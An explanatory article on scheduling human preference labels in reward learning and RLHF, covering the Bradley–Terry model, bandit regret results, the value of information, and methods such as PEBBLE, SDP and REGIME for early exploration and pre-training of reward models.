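# When to collect human preferences in reward learning: early feedback against feedback on a better policy

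## What is being timed when people are asked for preferences?

Reward learning trains an AI system for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system by trial and error to raise that score. An Atari game already keeps score, but nobody has a good reward function for scrambling an egg or writing a tactful reply. Reward learning bases the score on people's judgements instead, usually by showing someone two examples of behaviour and asking which is better.

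The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way, and later papers often cite it as the starting point.

In this arrangement, people judge behaviour that the system itself produces. That behaviour changes as the system trains, so the choice of when to ask also affects what people are asked about. They may see a robot fall over in the first hour and see it run near the end.

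### Once round the loop

Training involves two networks. The policy is the system being trained, which chooses actions or writes responses. The reward model, which Christiano and colleagues call the reward predictor, scores any behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this split as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it.

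In the 2017 robot experiments, a round went roughly like this. The policy controlled a simulated robot, and software cut clips of one to two seconds from the recording and showed them to a person in pairs. Each pair is a query. The person chose the better clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software discarded the "can't tell" answers, and each remaining answer is a preference label. A training step then adjusted the reward model to fit the labels collected so far as closely as possible, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model. The updated policy produced the next clips. For a language model, the query is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the other steps are the same.

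A preference label is always relative. Contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clips. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response people choose need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Early in training, that can mean choosing the less bad of two failures.

In the 2017 design, acting, labelling and reward fitting run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while people are still watching clips of what it did earlier. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this overlap one of their criteria for the work they cover, because they consider it key to making the method practical.

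### From a choice to a score

The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Write r(A) for the total score that the reward model gives to behaviour A. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, and if A scores 3 higher, it is about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert notes. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise gives the odds of a win.

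To fit the reward model, the training algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for confident predictions that turn out wrong:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the earlier example, where the scores differ by 1, the pair adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss if the person picks the clip with the higher score. If the person picks the other clip, the pair adds about 1.31, and training will push the two scores towards each other or reverse their order, as far as the other labels allow.

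People also misclick, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random, which lowers the 73% prediction to about 71%.

Two features of the loss make timing matter. First, it includes only pairs that people have compared, so the score of any other behaviour is an extrapolation. During training, the policy keeps moving into behaviour that nobody has compared yet, a change researchers call distribution shift. Second, the loss gives the earliest labels the same weight as the latest, unless the designers drop old ones. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari, training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels.

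Kaufmann and colleagues warn of a mismatch, since reward models are fitted to predict human choices but used to train policies. A reward model can do well on the labelled pairs and still produce a poor policy.

### Why labels run short

Reinforcement learning needs more experience than any person could review. The systems Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of it, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The method is practical because people label less than 1% of what the policy does, and the reward model scores the rest.

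The scarcity of labels depends on the task. The 2017 experiments used 700 human queries for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. By the authors' estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 in computing for the same run. Labels for language models can cost far more. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Such a contract might run for six weeks, with the vendor delivering labels in weekly batches. Vendors schedule specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so a team that realises it should collect its labels later cannot always postpone.

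AI systems now supply many labels in place of people, at far lower cost. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. A project that uses human judges has a label budget, which is the total number of labels it can afford, and needs a collection schedule, which sets how many to gather at each point in training.

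Comparing schedules properly takes many runs of the same task, and paying people to label each one is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a synthetic labeller, a program that answers queries from a known true reward. They take a task that already has a reward function, hide the function from the policy, and have the program pick whichever clip earned more reward. The program answers immediately, and researchers can measure the final policy's true reward, which they cannot do when the only standard is a person's judgment.

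The weakness is that such a labeller, unlike a person, never errs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes simulated labellers with human failings. One chooses between clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, one makes a mistake 10% of the time, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Others declare ties, or refuse to answer when both clips are poor. Refusals matter for timing because a beginner policy will produce more pairs of poor clips than a skilled one. But these failings stay constant through a run. None of the simulated labellers gets tired, learns the task or answers a day late, so experiments that use them leave out part of what makes timing hard with real people.

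### Three timings

The simplest plan is to collect all labels before training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI and human feedback for language models, describes this as the typical set-up, in which the reward model learns from responses sampled from the initial policy and then scores everything the policy writes afterwards. People can do their work in one block, developers can test the reward model before anything depends on it, and the policy trains towards a fixed target. However, the labels don't cover anything the policy learns to do later.

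Alternatively, a project can spread its labels through training. The *SENIOR* algorithm (2025) makes a fixed number of queries every K steps. Christiano and colleagues used label annealing, querying often at the start and gradually less often afterwards. With language models, spreading labels usually means periodically training a new reward model on the latest policy, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes as time-consuming.

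Spreading feedback collection over training also means that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) warns that training can become unstable when the policy's behaviour and the feedback it trains on both shift. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the changing reward by choosing reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate it. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested, rescores all of the policy's past experience each time the reward model changes.

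The remaining option is to delay collecting labels until the policy is better. A policy with no reward has no signal for improving at the task, so the early training has to come from something other than preference labels. PEBBLE first rewards the policy for reaching a wide variety of situations, regardless of their value for the task, and only then asks people for preferences. Human demonstrations can also provide the early training, where people are able to give them. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the delay furthest, with an algorithm that gathers exploratory behaviour chosen to cover the range of possibilities before it makes any queries to people. In these exploration methods, a "better" policy is one that behaves in more varied ways, which doesn't make it skilled at the task.

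The categories overlap in practice. Developers of language models commonly collect comparisons on a model that has already learned from written examples of good answers. These comparisons come late relative to the start of the model's training as an assistant, but developers may collect all of them before reinforcement learning begins.

### Fresh labels and stale ones

People asked for preferences late in training may still be comparing clips from early in training, because many algorithms store everything the policy has done and draw their queries from that store. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as wasteful, since answers about old behaviour have little effect on what the current policy learns, and proposes drawing queries only from recent behaviour.

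The standard terms for the difference are on-policy and off-policy. Labels are on-policy if the current version of the policy produced the behaviour being labelled, and off-policy if the behaviour came from older versions or other sources. The same words also describe reinforcement learning algorithms. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy using only its recent experience, while an off-policy algorithm reuses old experience. The two usages are independent, so an off-policy algorithm can learn from a reward model trained with on-policy labels.

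Lambert notes that people who train language models use "on-policy" more loosely, to include any preference data that come from the current family of models. A label can therefore be a version or more out of date and still count as on-policy.

"Early" can also mean different things. Within one training run, it refers to the period just after the start, when a robot's policy may be a network with random settings. Language model developers also train in series, collecting comparisons on one version, using them to train the next, and repeating. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. An early label in such a series describes the output of an earlier version that could already write fluent answers. Evidence that early labels on a flailing robot are of little use would therefore not apply directly to these labels. Early batches from a vendor can also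 be poor regardless of the policy, because the labellers and the team are still settling what the instructions mean. Lambert expects teams to throw out more of those batches.

### The trade-off

Christiano and colleagues explain in an appendix that their tapering schedule balances "the importance of having a good predictor from the start" against the need to keep the reward model up to date as the policy improves and reaches unfamiliar situations. Early labels influence all later training because the policy is optimised against the reward model's scores from the start, however bad those scores are. But these labels describe behaviour the policy will soon abandon. Labels collected later describe the behaviour that matters more, but much of the training is already done by then. With an unlimited supply, people could be asked for labels constantly, but when the number is fixed, collecting more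 at the start leaves fewer for the rest of the run.

Two delays in the loop make it harder to choose when to collect preferences. Agent lag (a working term, not a standard one) is the time the policy takes to adapt to the latest reward model. Label lag is the time between the policy producing a behaviour and the reward model receiving the label for it.

Agent lag is a reason to wait between rounds of questions. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) let policies train for longer between feedback sessions with real people, in the hope that the clips would show what the current reward model led to. Label lag comes partly from the way people work. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects queries in batches so that several people can answer at once. That gets a large set of answers back sooner, but if the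 policy keeps training in the meantime, the whole batch describes the policy as it was before anyone answered.

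## What does feedback gathered early buy?

A label collected early is used for more of the training run than one collected late, which is an advantage if it matters how the policy behaves during training. It also reaches the reward model before the policy's behavior has become settled. This helps if the policy would struggle to recover from a bad start.

### How long a label stays in use

Suppose that training lasts T steps, and that a label arriving at step t improves behaviour by an average amount g at every later step. Then

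value of the label = (T − t) × g

If T is 1,000 and g is 0.02, a label that arrives at step 100 is worth 18, and one that arrives at step 900 is worth 2. If each label costs 5 in the same units, labels are worth buying only until step 750.

The formula assumes that g is the same whenever the label arrives, which overstates the value of early labels because they go out of date. It also counts behaviour at every step, which makes sense for a system that affects people while it learns. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 per patient to evaluate whether a treatment worked. The patients treated during the trial matter too, so finding out early which treatment works has a direct benefit.

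A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without hurting anyone, and its developers usually want only the final policy. In that case, (T − t) drops out of the formula. A label is worth whatever it adds to the final policy, whether it arrived at step 100 or step 700. The policy needs enough time to learn from the label, but any more time adds nothing.

### Paying to see a reward

The clearest results on length of use concern bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A learner faces several machines with unknown average payouts and plays one per round. Its regret is the total payout it loses, on average, by not playing the best machine every time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) adds a fixed query cost. The learner always receives the payout, but it must pay this cost to see the amount.

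They argue that the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If the learner skips a query, it enters the next round with the same knowledge and one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth making in one round can't be worth making in the next.

The remaining problem is when to stop. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, analyse a simple rule that buys labels in the first n rounds and none afterwards. The labels cost c each, or cn in total. The loss from choosing worse machines is at most about TK/√n, where T is the number of rounds and K is a constant that depends on the learning algorithm. The sum of the two is smallest when

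n = (TK / 2c)^(2/3)

For a million rounds, with K = 1 and c = 0.5, this gives 10,000 labels, all in the first 1% of the run. A run eight times as long would justify only four times as many labels. Tucker and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). When an algorithm can see every payout without penalty, good algorithms keep regret growth to √T. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be 10,000 at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

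A label budget limits the total number of queries instead of penalizing each one. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis et al., 2021) studies this setting. If the learner can use all B queries from the start, the best achievable regret over T rounds is proportional to T/√B, so four times the budget halves the regret. If the queries become available only in the last B rounds, regret grows in proportion to T, because the learner chooses without feedback for almost the whole run.

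Efroni and colleagues also prove that, in a simple bandit, any strategy can be rearranged to make all its queries first without changing its expected regret. The learner gains no information from rounds without a query, so those rounds can come last. Once the queries are done, the learner can use the answers in every remaining round.

These results concern total regret, the sum of losses over the whole run. When only the final choice counts, the relevant measure is simple regret, the gap between the machine the learner ends up choosing and the best one. If the machines don't change, a hundred observations are as informative late in the run as early. Krueger and colleagues point out that minimizing total regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret, citing a proof that an algorithm with low total regret can't also have very low simple regret. Keeping total regret low means rarely playing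 machines that look worse, which leaves the learner less sure that they are worse.

The bandit results therefore give little reason to collect labels early if a project evaluates only its final policy. The argument for early labels then has to rest on path dependence.

### A bad start can persist

In reinforcement learning, what the policy learns now affects what it experiences next, so early scores can have lasting effects even if later scores are better.

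An unfitted reward model has random settings, so its scores are arbitrary, but they still affect what the policy learns. Suppose it happens to give slightly higher scores when a game character stands in a corner. Training then makes the policy stand in corners more often. Most of the clips people compare now show corners, and the reward model learns little from them about the rest of the screen. Even if a few labels correct the scores, the policy rarely leaves the corner by then, so it produces few examples of better play for the corrected scores to reward.

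Christiano and colleagues took precautions against this in their Atari experiments. Before reinforcement learning began, they collected 500 comparisons of clips from a randomly initialised policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They said this was meant to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy based on an untrained predictor". The 500 comparisons were about 9% of the labels in the human-feedback runs. On the robot tasks, the initial share was 25%, or 175 labels, but they mention the extra reward-model training only for Atari.

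Christiano and colleagues tested their method with several parts removed, but not the warm-up, so their experiments don't show how much it helped. Their use of a warm-up shows that they considered a bad start a real danger, but not how often one occurs or whether it is in fact irreversible.

On the robot tasks, they also used a remedy that needs no labels, an entropy bonus that gives the policy a small extra reward for varying its actions. They added it because their learning algorithm could otherwise explore too little when the reward changed. A policy that keeps trying alternatives has more chances to recover from bad early scores, so the case for early labels is weaker when exploration is strong.

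Path dependence justifies collecting only enough early labels for the reward model to send the policy in a reasonable direction. Collecting more at that stage needs another justification. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, the results were poor. How to spread the labels after a warm-up is a separate problem.

### What an answer is worth

Both arguments assume that all labels are equally useful, but some questions are worth much more than others. The expected value of information measures a question's worth as the average result of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the average result of choosing without it. By this measure, a question has no value if none of its possible answers would change a choice, even if we would learn something from them.

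For example, suppose a robot can walk with gait A or gait B, and there is a 70% chance that people prefer A. Each episode (one attempt at the task) earns 10 points with the preferred gait and 0 with the other. Without feedback, the robot should use A, which earns an expected 7 points per episode. Asking people which gait they prefer would raise this to 10 if their answer were perfectly reliable, so asking is worth 3 points per episode. If the chance that people prefer A were 95%, asking would be worth only 0.5 points per episode.

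If answers are right only 70% of the time, a single question is worth nothing, because an answer of "B" only makes the odds even and gives the robot no reason to switch. If two independent answers both favour B, there is a 70% chance that B is preferred, and the robot should switch. This happens 21% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.84 points per episode on average.

Krueger and colleagues warn that a learner that values each query on its own will often stop asking too soon, because no single answer would change its choice. They suggest estimating how many queries in a row it would take to change that choice, then comparing their total cost with the loss the learner risks by committing now.

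The number of remaining episodes matters here too. In one of their methods for larger problems, the number of times to query a particular action in a particular situation is

N = k × E × VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated value per episode of knowing the reward, c is the cost of a query and k sets how readily the learner asks. With 1,000 episodes left, the formula justifies ten times as many queries as with 100. This is the length-of-use argument again, with the gain per step now depending on the question.

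Early in training, the reward model is uncertain about nearly everything, so almost any label is informative. But Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different parameter settings of a reward model lead to the same behaviour, so queries that only distinguish between those settings are wasted. The standard method chooses queries to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. In their experiments, choosing queries by their effect on things like the ranking of behaviours was up to 85% better at learning rewards that carried over to new domains.

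Christiano and colleagues said that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. They instead chose clips on which several reward models disagreed. They called this a crude approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks. Calculating the expected value of information would require predicting how each answer would change the policy and what that change would be worth.

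### When some situations are hard to reach

A bandit player can try any machine in any round, but a robot may have to cross a room before anyone can judge how it opens the door on the far side. Krueger and colleagues describe several complications that follow. Some situations are unavoidable, like the starting position in chess, and knowing their reward can't help the learner choose. Others are hard to reach, so the learner has to count the effort of getting there as well as the query fee. The learner can also learn how the environment works without querying, and sometimes it should do this first to ask better questions later.

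Schulze and Evans illustrate the point with two small mazes. In Late Fork, every route passes through the same corridor and the only choice comes at the end. The learner should query only at the fork, because it will collect the corridor's rewards whatever it does. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the beginning and each route has its own series of rewards. All of those rewards affect which route is better, so the learner should query everywhere.

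A rule that queries every action at the start will waste queries on the corridor. Schulze and Evans compared a simple rule that queried each action on its first N visits with a planner that simulated possible futures before deciding whether to query. The planner earned more on 25 random problems, averaging 60.2 points against 55.7, and on every fork maze with 30 episodes. With 50 episodes, the simple rule earned more on all four mazes, with 42.9 points against 32.9 on the hardest. The extra episodes gave it more time to benefit from its early queries, and the planner's fixed number of simulations covered less of the larger problem. Schulze and Evans add that the mazes suited the simple rule because no action needed many more queries than the others.

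The value of an early question can be hard to recognise because the penalty for asking is immediate, while the benefit comes only if the learner uses the answer well over many later steps. In a bandit with 15 rounds, the planner still wrongly rated not asking above asking after 100,000 simulations. Some standard exploration methods fail completely because they never ask. They plan as if a guess about the rewards were correct, which would make it pointless to accept a penalty to see the rewards.

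All of these experiments use numerical rewards, tiny environments and immediate answers. They give reasons for collecting feedback early and show when those reasons weaken, but they don't establish how many comparisons a large neural network needs at the start.

### Waiting until a question matters

If some early questions turn out not to matter, a project could save its labels until it is clear which questions do. In a simple bandit, waiting has no advantage, because the learner gains no information without a query. When situations vary, however, experience can reveal which choices the learner will face, and a question that seemed pointless earlier may become useful.

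Efroni and colleagues give an example in which querying at every opportunity fails badly. An adversary presents one situation whenever the learner has a query available and a second situation whenever it doesn't. A learner that uses each query as soon as it is available never sees a reward in the second situation, and its regret is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. Real training runs aren't designed to defeat the learner in this way, but querying early can still leave no queries for situations that come later. Efroni and colleagues propose querying only when the uncertainty about an action is larger than one over the square root of the budget. Ignoring constants, that threshold is 0.1 for a budget of 100 queries and 0.01 for a budget of 10,000.

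In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) decide when to ask the user a question by the expected value of the answer. They first train policies for many versions of a task, such as driving with different preferences about speed and lane. At deployment, the robot keeps a probability that the user wants each version. At each step it considers pairs of possible actions and estimates how much learning the user's preference between them would improve its expected results. It asks about the pair with the largest gain if that gain exceeds a threshold. For instance, a simulated car would ask whether the user prefers to brake or to overtake on the right when it is stuck behind a slower car, but not on an empty road, where the answer would be useless.

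In a study with 22 people, this method asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a method that asked when it was most uncertain and 8.8 for one that asked at random. Among users who cared most about speed, its average speed differed from their preference by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for the uncertainty-based method and 11.3% for the random one. Users also rated it higher for asking at important moments. In small grid mazes, the uncertainty-based method did worse than random questioning, apparently because it was often uncertain about the goal when the answer made little difference to what it should do.

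The study supports waiting in a system that can already drive. Its policies had learned from known rewards before the robot asked any questions, and the robot needed those policies to estimate the value of a question. Myers and colleagues did not compare their method with asking everything at the start, and they assumed that people answer immediately. Their estimate also ignores questions the robot might ask later, so it could miss cases where it would take several answers to change the decision. A system that starts with a random policy has no trained policies to compare, so it needs some labels or another source of knowledge about the task before anyone can calculate which questions can wait.

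## What if the early policy shows nothing worth judging?

A policy that starts with random settings needs some labels early, but its behaviour may give people almost nothing to compare. According to *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a random policy reaches few of the situations that matter for the task, and its movements rarely add up to recognisable behaviour, so people struggle to say which of two clips is better. For example, a four-legged robot whose motors receive random commands twitches on the spot. If every clip shows twitching, the reward model can't learn whether walking is better than standing, however many labels people give.

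When a pair shows nothing worth judging, people who answer "can't tell" spend time without producing a label, and those who guess produce labels that are little better than random.

### How much one comparison can reveal

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number. The simplest case is a linear reward with one feature. A feature is a number computed from the clip, such as the distance walked, and the reward is that number multiplied by an unknown weight w. If the features of two clips differ by d, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the first clip is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wd)), and their answer carries this much information about w:

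information = p(1 − p) × d²

The formula comes from the derivative of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to w. This derivative is (1 − p)d if the person chooses the first clip, which happens with probability p, and −pd if they choose the other, which happens with probability 1 − p. The information is the average of the squared derivative, which is p(1 − p)d².

Suppose the true weight is 1. If the clips differ by 0.1, p is about 0.525 and the information is about 0.0025. If they differ by 1, p is about 0.73 and the information is about 0.20, roughly 80 times as much. Information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly one over the square root of the total. Reducing that error to 0.5 would take about 1,600 comparisons at a difference of 0.1, but only about 20 at a difference of 1. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs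 for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing two identical alternatives gives no information.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this theory to reward models for language models, concludes that an ideal comparison needs an uncertain outcome as well as a large difference in features. With a weight of 1, the information peaks at about 0.44 when the clips differ by 2.4. It falls to 0.17 at a difference of 5, because people would then pick the better clip more than 99% of the time. For early clips, the answer is usually uncertain, but only because the clips are nearly the same. A rule that selects pairs only for uncertain answers would favour these pairs, which provide little information.

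When a reward depends on several features, comparing two clips gives information only about the features that differ between them. Two clips of twitching may differ a lot in leg angles but not at all in distance covered, so we can't learn from the labels how much weight the reward should give to distance.

The calculation assumes that people make more mistakes on close pairs. A synthetic labeller that never errs would pick the better clip even at a difference of 0.1, so experiments with such labellers make early clips look easier to judge than they are for people. These experiments can still show what happens when the policy never reaches the situations that matter.

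### Changing the behaviour before the first query

PEBBLE has the policy explore before anyone judges its behavior. During this phase, the algorithm rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward for each situation is the logarithm of its distance to one of the nearest situations in the algorithm's stored experience. In the experiments, this phase lasted 10,000 steps and used no labels.

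Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a synthetic labeller that made no errors. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 labels but didn't match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The two methods also differ in their learning algorithms and in how they choose queries, so we can't attribute the whole difference to exploration. In a narrower test on the four-legged robot, they added exploration to a version of PEBBLE that already rescored old experience, and it learned faster and reached better final performance. Adding exploration to the reimplemented 2017 method helped on two of the three robots.

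Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied clips, which let the labeller give more useful answers. That is plausible, but exploration also teaches the policy to move and collects experience that PEBBLE later learns from. Because the labeller made no errors, the comparison also can't show whether the clips became easier for people to judge. The team taught a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 labels of their own, so people can give useful labels for PEBBLE's clips, but this result doesn't show how much exploration contributed.

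Varied behaviour may still miss what the task requires. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard to explore, the player must get through a long series of obstacles before much happens. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert, before collecting any labels. The policy then played the game, and the first 500 labels were comparisons between clips of that play. The schedule with the most labels added another 6,300 during training.

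"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" reports experiments on nine games, mostly with a synthetic labeller. Policies trained from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels didn't help in Hero. Demonstrations greatly improved the results on all three. They also helped in Q\*bert, where a policy with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, improved results significantly.

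The halving of human time counts only labels. An expert game tester had already recorded the demonstrations for an earlier project, so someone starting from nothing would also have to find an expert and pay for the recordings. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was the obstacle. In most of the other games they made no significant difference, and in Enduro they did harm, probably because the expert played worse than the trained policies.

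The recordings also provided labels without human annotation. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the policy's initial play with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's clip as better. This produced 1,000 extra labelled pairs from 500 initial queries. The extra labels improved results in the three games that were hard to explore. In Private Eye, the policy did much worse than simple imitation when trained on ordinary preferences without the automatic labels. But these labels are only safe to use if the expert's play is in fact better. They lowered the score in Breakout, where the expert had not used the best strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

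People can also try to supply the missing guidance through their preferences. The human labellers in this study favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting reward trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance because they showed the whole route.

### Giving the reward model a head start

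If nearly everything a random policy does is bad, people don't need to spend labels on it. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use this to get something out of behaviour that isn't worth judging. Their method, SDP, has two phases before the first query:

1. A random policy collects experience, 50,000 steps of it in the main experiments. The software assigns every step the lowest possible reward, and the reward model learns to predict that score.
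2. The policy trains briefly on the same data and then acts in the environment. This changes its behaviour, and the software draws the first queries only from the new behaviour.

Without the first phase, the reward model would give random scores to the early policy's flailing until people corrected them. The second phase spares people from having to judge that flailing. In a test that used numerical ratings instead of preferences, dropping either phase made the results worse.

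Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-based algorithms, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never significantly worsened it. They counted a gain in either final performance or performance over the whole run as an improvement, which gave each combination two chances to succeed, but 23 is still far more than we would expect from luck. They also ran a study with 16 people, most of whom had some background in AI. With only 40 labels on a pendulum task and 48 on one that involved swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures.

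SDP depends on the data being bad. Muslimani and Taylor define suitable data as behaviour whose reward is close to the minimum at every step, but without the true reward they can't check this and have to rely on a reasonable guess. On a task where standing still already earns half the available points, a random policy could behave acceptably by chance, and SDP would train the reward model to score that behaviour as worthless, an error that later labels would have to correct.

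Training on other tasks can teach a reward model more than that flailing is bad. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier robot tasks, such as opening windows and drawers. They used meta-learning, which searches for initial settings that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. Each time new labels arrived, they reset the reward model to these settings and adapted it again to all the labels for the new task, which worked better than continuing from its latest settings.

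On six tasks that the reward model had not seen, this method generally matched PEBBLE's performance with about one-twentieth of the queries, using synthetic labels. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, so a twentieth is still 1,250, more than most people would be willing to provide. Hejna and Sadigh chose easier tasks for their experiments with human feedback. They found that when several reward models disagreed about a query, its two clips often looked identical to people, so they let people skip such queries and chose more queries at random.

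The human experiments also support the idea that better early behaviour makes labelling easier. On the two tasks with a robot arm, pre-training the reward model improved scores, and people had less trouble answering the pre-trained system's queries than PEBBLE's. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the pre-trained reward led the arm to interact with objects, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart.

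Knowledge from other tasks can also be misleading. On a door-closing task, the arm could succeed by slamming into the door, and PEBBLE made some progress from human feedback. But the pre-trained reward model rewarded the arm for first grasping the handle, which it didn't need to do. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a new task very different from the old ones.

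Demonstrations can also help decide what to ask first. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people who demonstrate a task attend to some parts more than others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to a person. A reward estimated from those demonstrations will probably be right about the laptop but wrong about the person, and a standard method will waste its early queries correcting the error.

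The method first sorts the features by how well the demonstrations covered them. It then builds an informed prior, a starting belief about the weights. The prior keeps the estimate for the laptop, treats every weight on distance from the person as equally plausible, and holds the weights on irrelevant objects near zero. The robot asks whichever question should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the weight on distance from the person, so the robot picks pairs that differ in that distance, which makes d in the earlier formula large for the feature that needs labels.

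In simulation, the informed prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four queries in one set-up where the demonstrations had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, the prior significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries, and so did telling people which feature to concentrate on. However, Merker and colleagues gave the system the correct list of neglected features in that study. In simulation, when the list wrongly included a feature that the demonstrations had covered well, the system discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

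This evidence applies only to choosing among clips that are already varied. The robot picked its queries from a bank of 50,000 ready-made movements, randomly deformed for variety. If a policy can only twitch, no two of its clips differ in distance from the person, so even a perfect prior could not help the robot pick a useful comparison.

### Exploring first, with a guarantee

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* turns the idea of preparing the behaviour into a theorem. Its algorithm, REGIME, has five steps:

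1. The algorithm learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, without using any reward.
2. With this model, it finds the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It repeats this until it has as many pairs as it needs labels.
3. It runs each pair of policies to produce two recordings.
4. People compare all the pairs in one batch, and several people can work at once.
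5. The algorithm fits a reward to the answers and computes the best policy for that reward.

The second step discounts differences that earlier pairs have already covered. Suppose a robot has two features, speed and posture, and each starts with a coverage of 1. A pair that differs in only one feature scores the size of the difference divided by the square root of that feature's coverage. A pair that differs by 2 in speed scores 2, and choosing it raises the coverage of speed by 2², to 5. Another such pair would now score 2/√5, or about 0.9. A pair that differs by 1 in posture still scores 1, so the algorithm picks it next.

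The number of labels the proof requires grows in proportion to

κ² × m² / ε²

where m is the number of features, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and κ is the largest possible value of 1 / [p(1 − p)]. The expression leaves out constants and some other factors. Halving the acceptable shortfall takes four times as many labels. The number of situations in the environment doesn't appear. In an algorithm that Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2021, which asks for labels in every round, the requirement also grows with the square of the number of situations. REGIME needs about as much experience of the environment, but people don't have to label the part that only serves to learn how the environment works.

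Because REGIME chooses its pairs before anyone has expressed a preference, it can pick recordings that differ but can't ensure that people's answers will be uncertain. This disadvantage is reflected in κ, which is about 22 when the largest gap in total reward between two recordings is 3, and about 22,000 when the gap is 10. The paper also proposes a version in which people compare single actions instead of whole recordings, which usually makes the largest gap much smaller.

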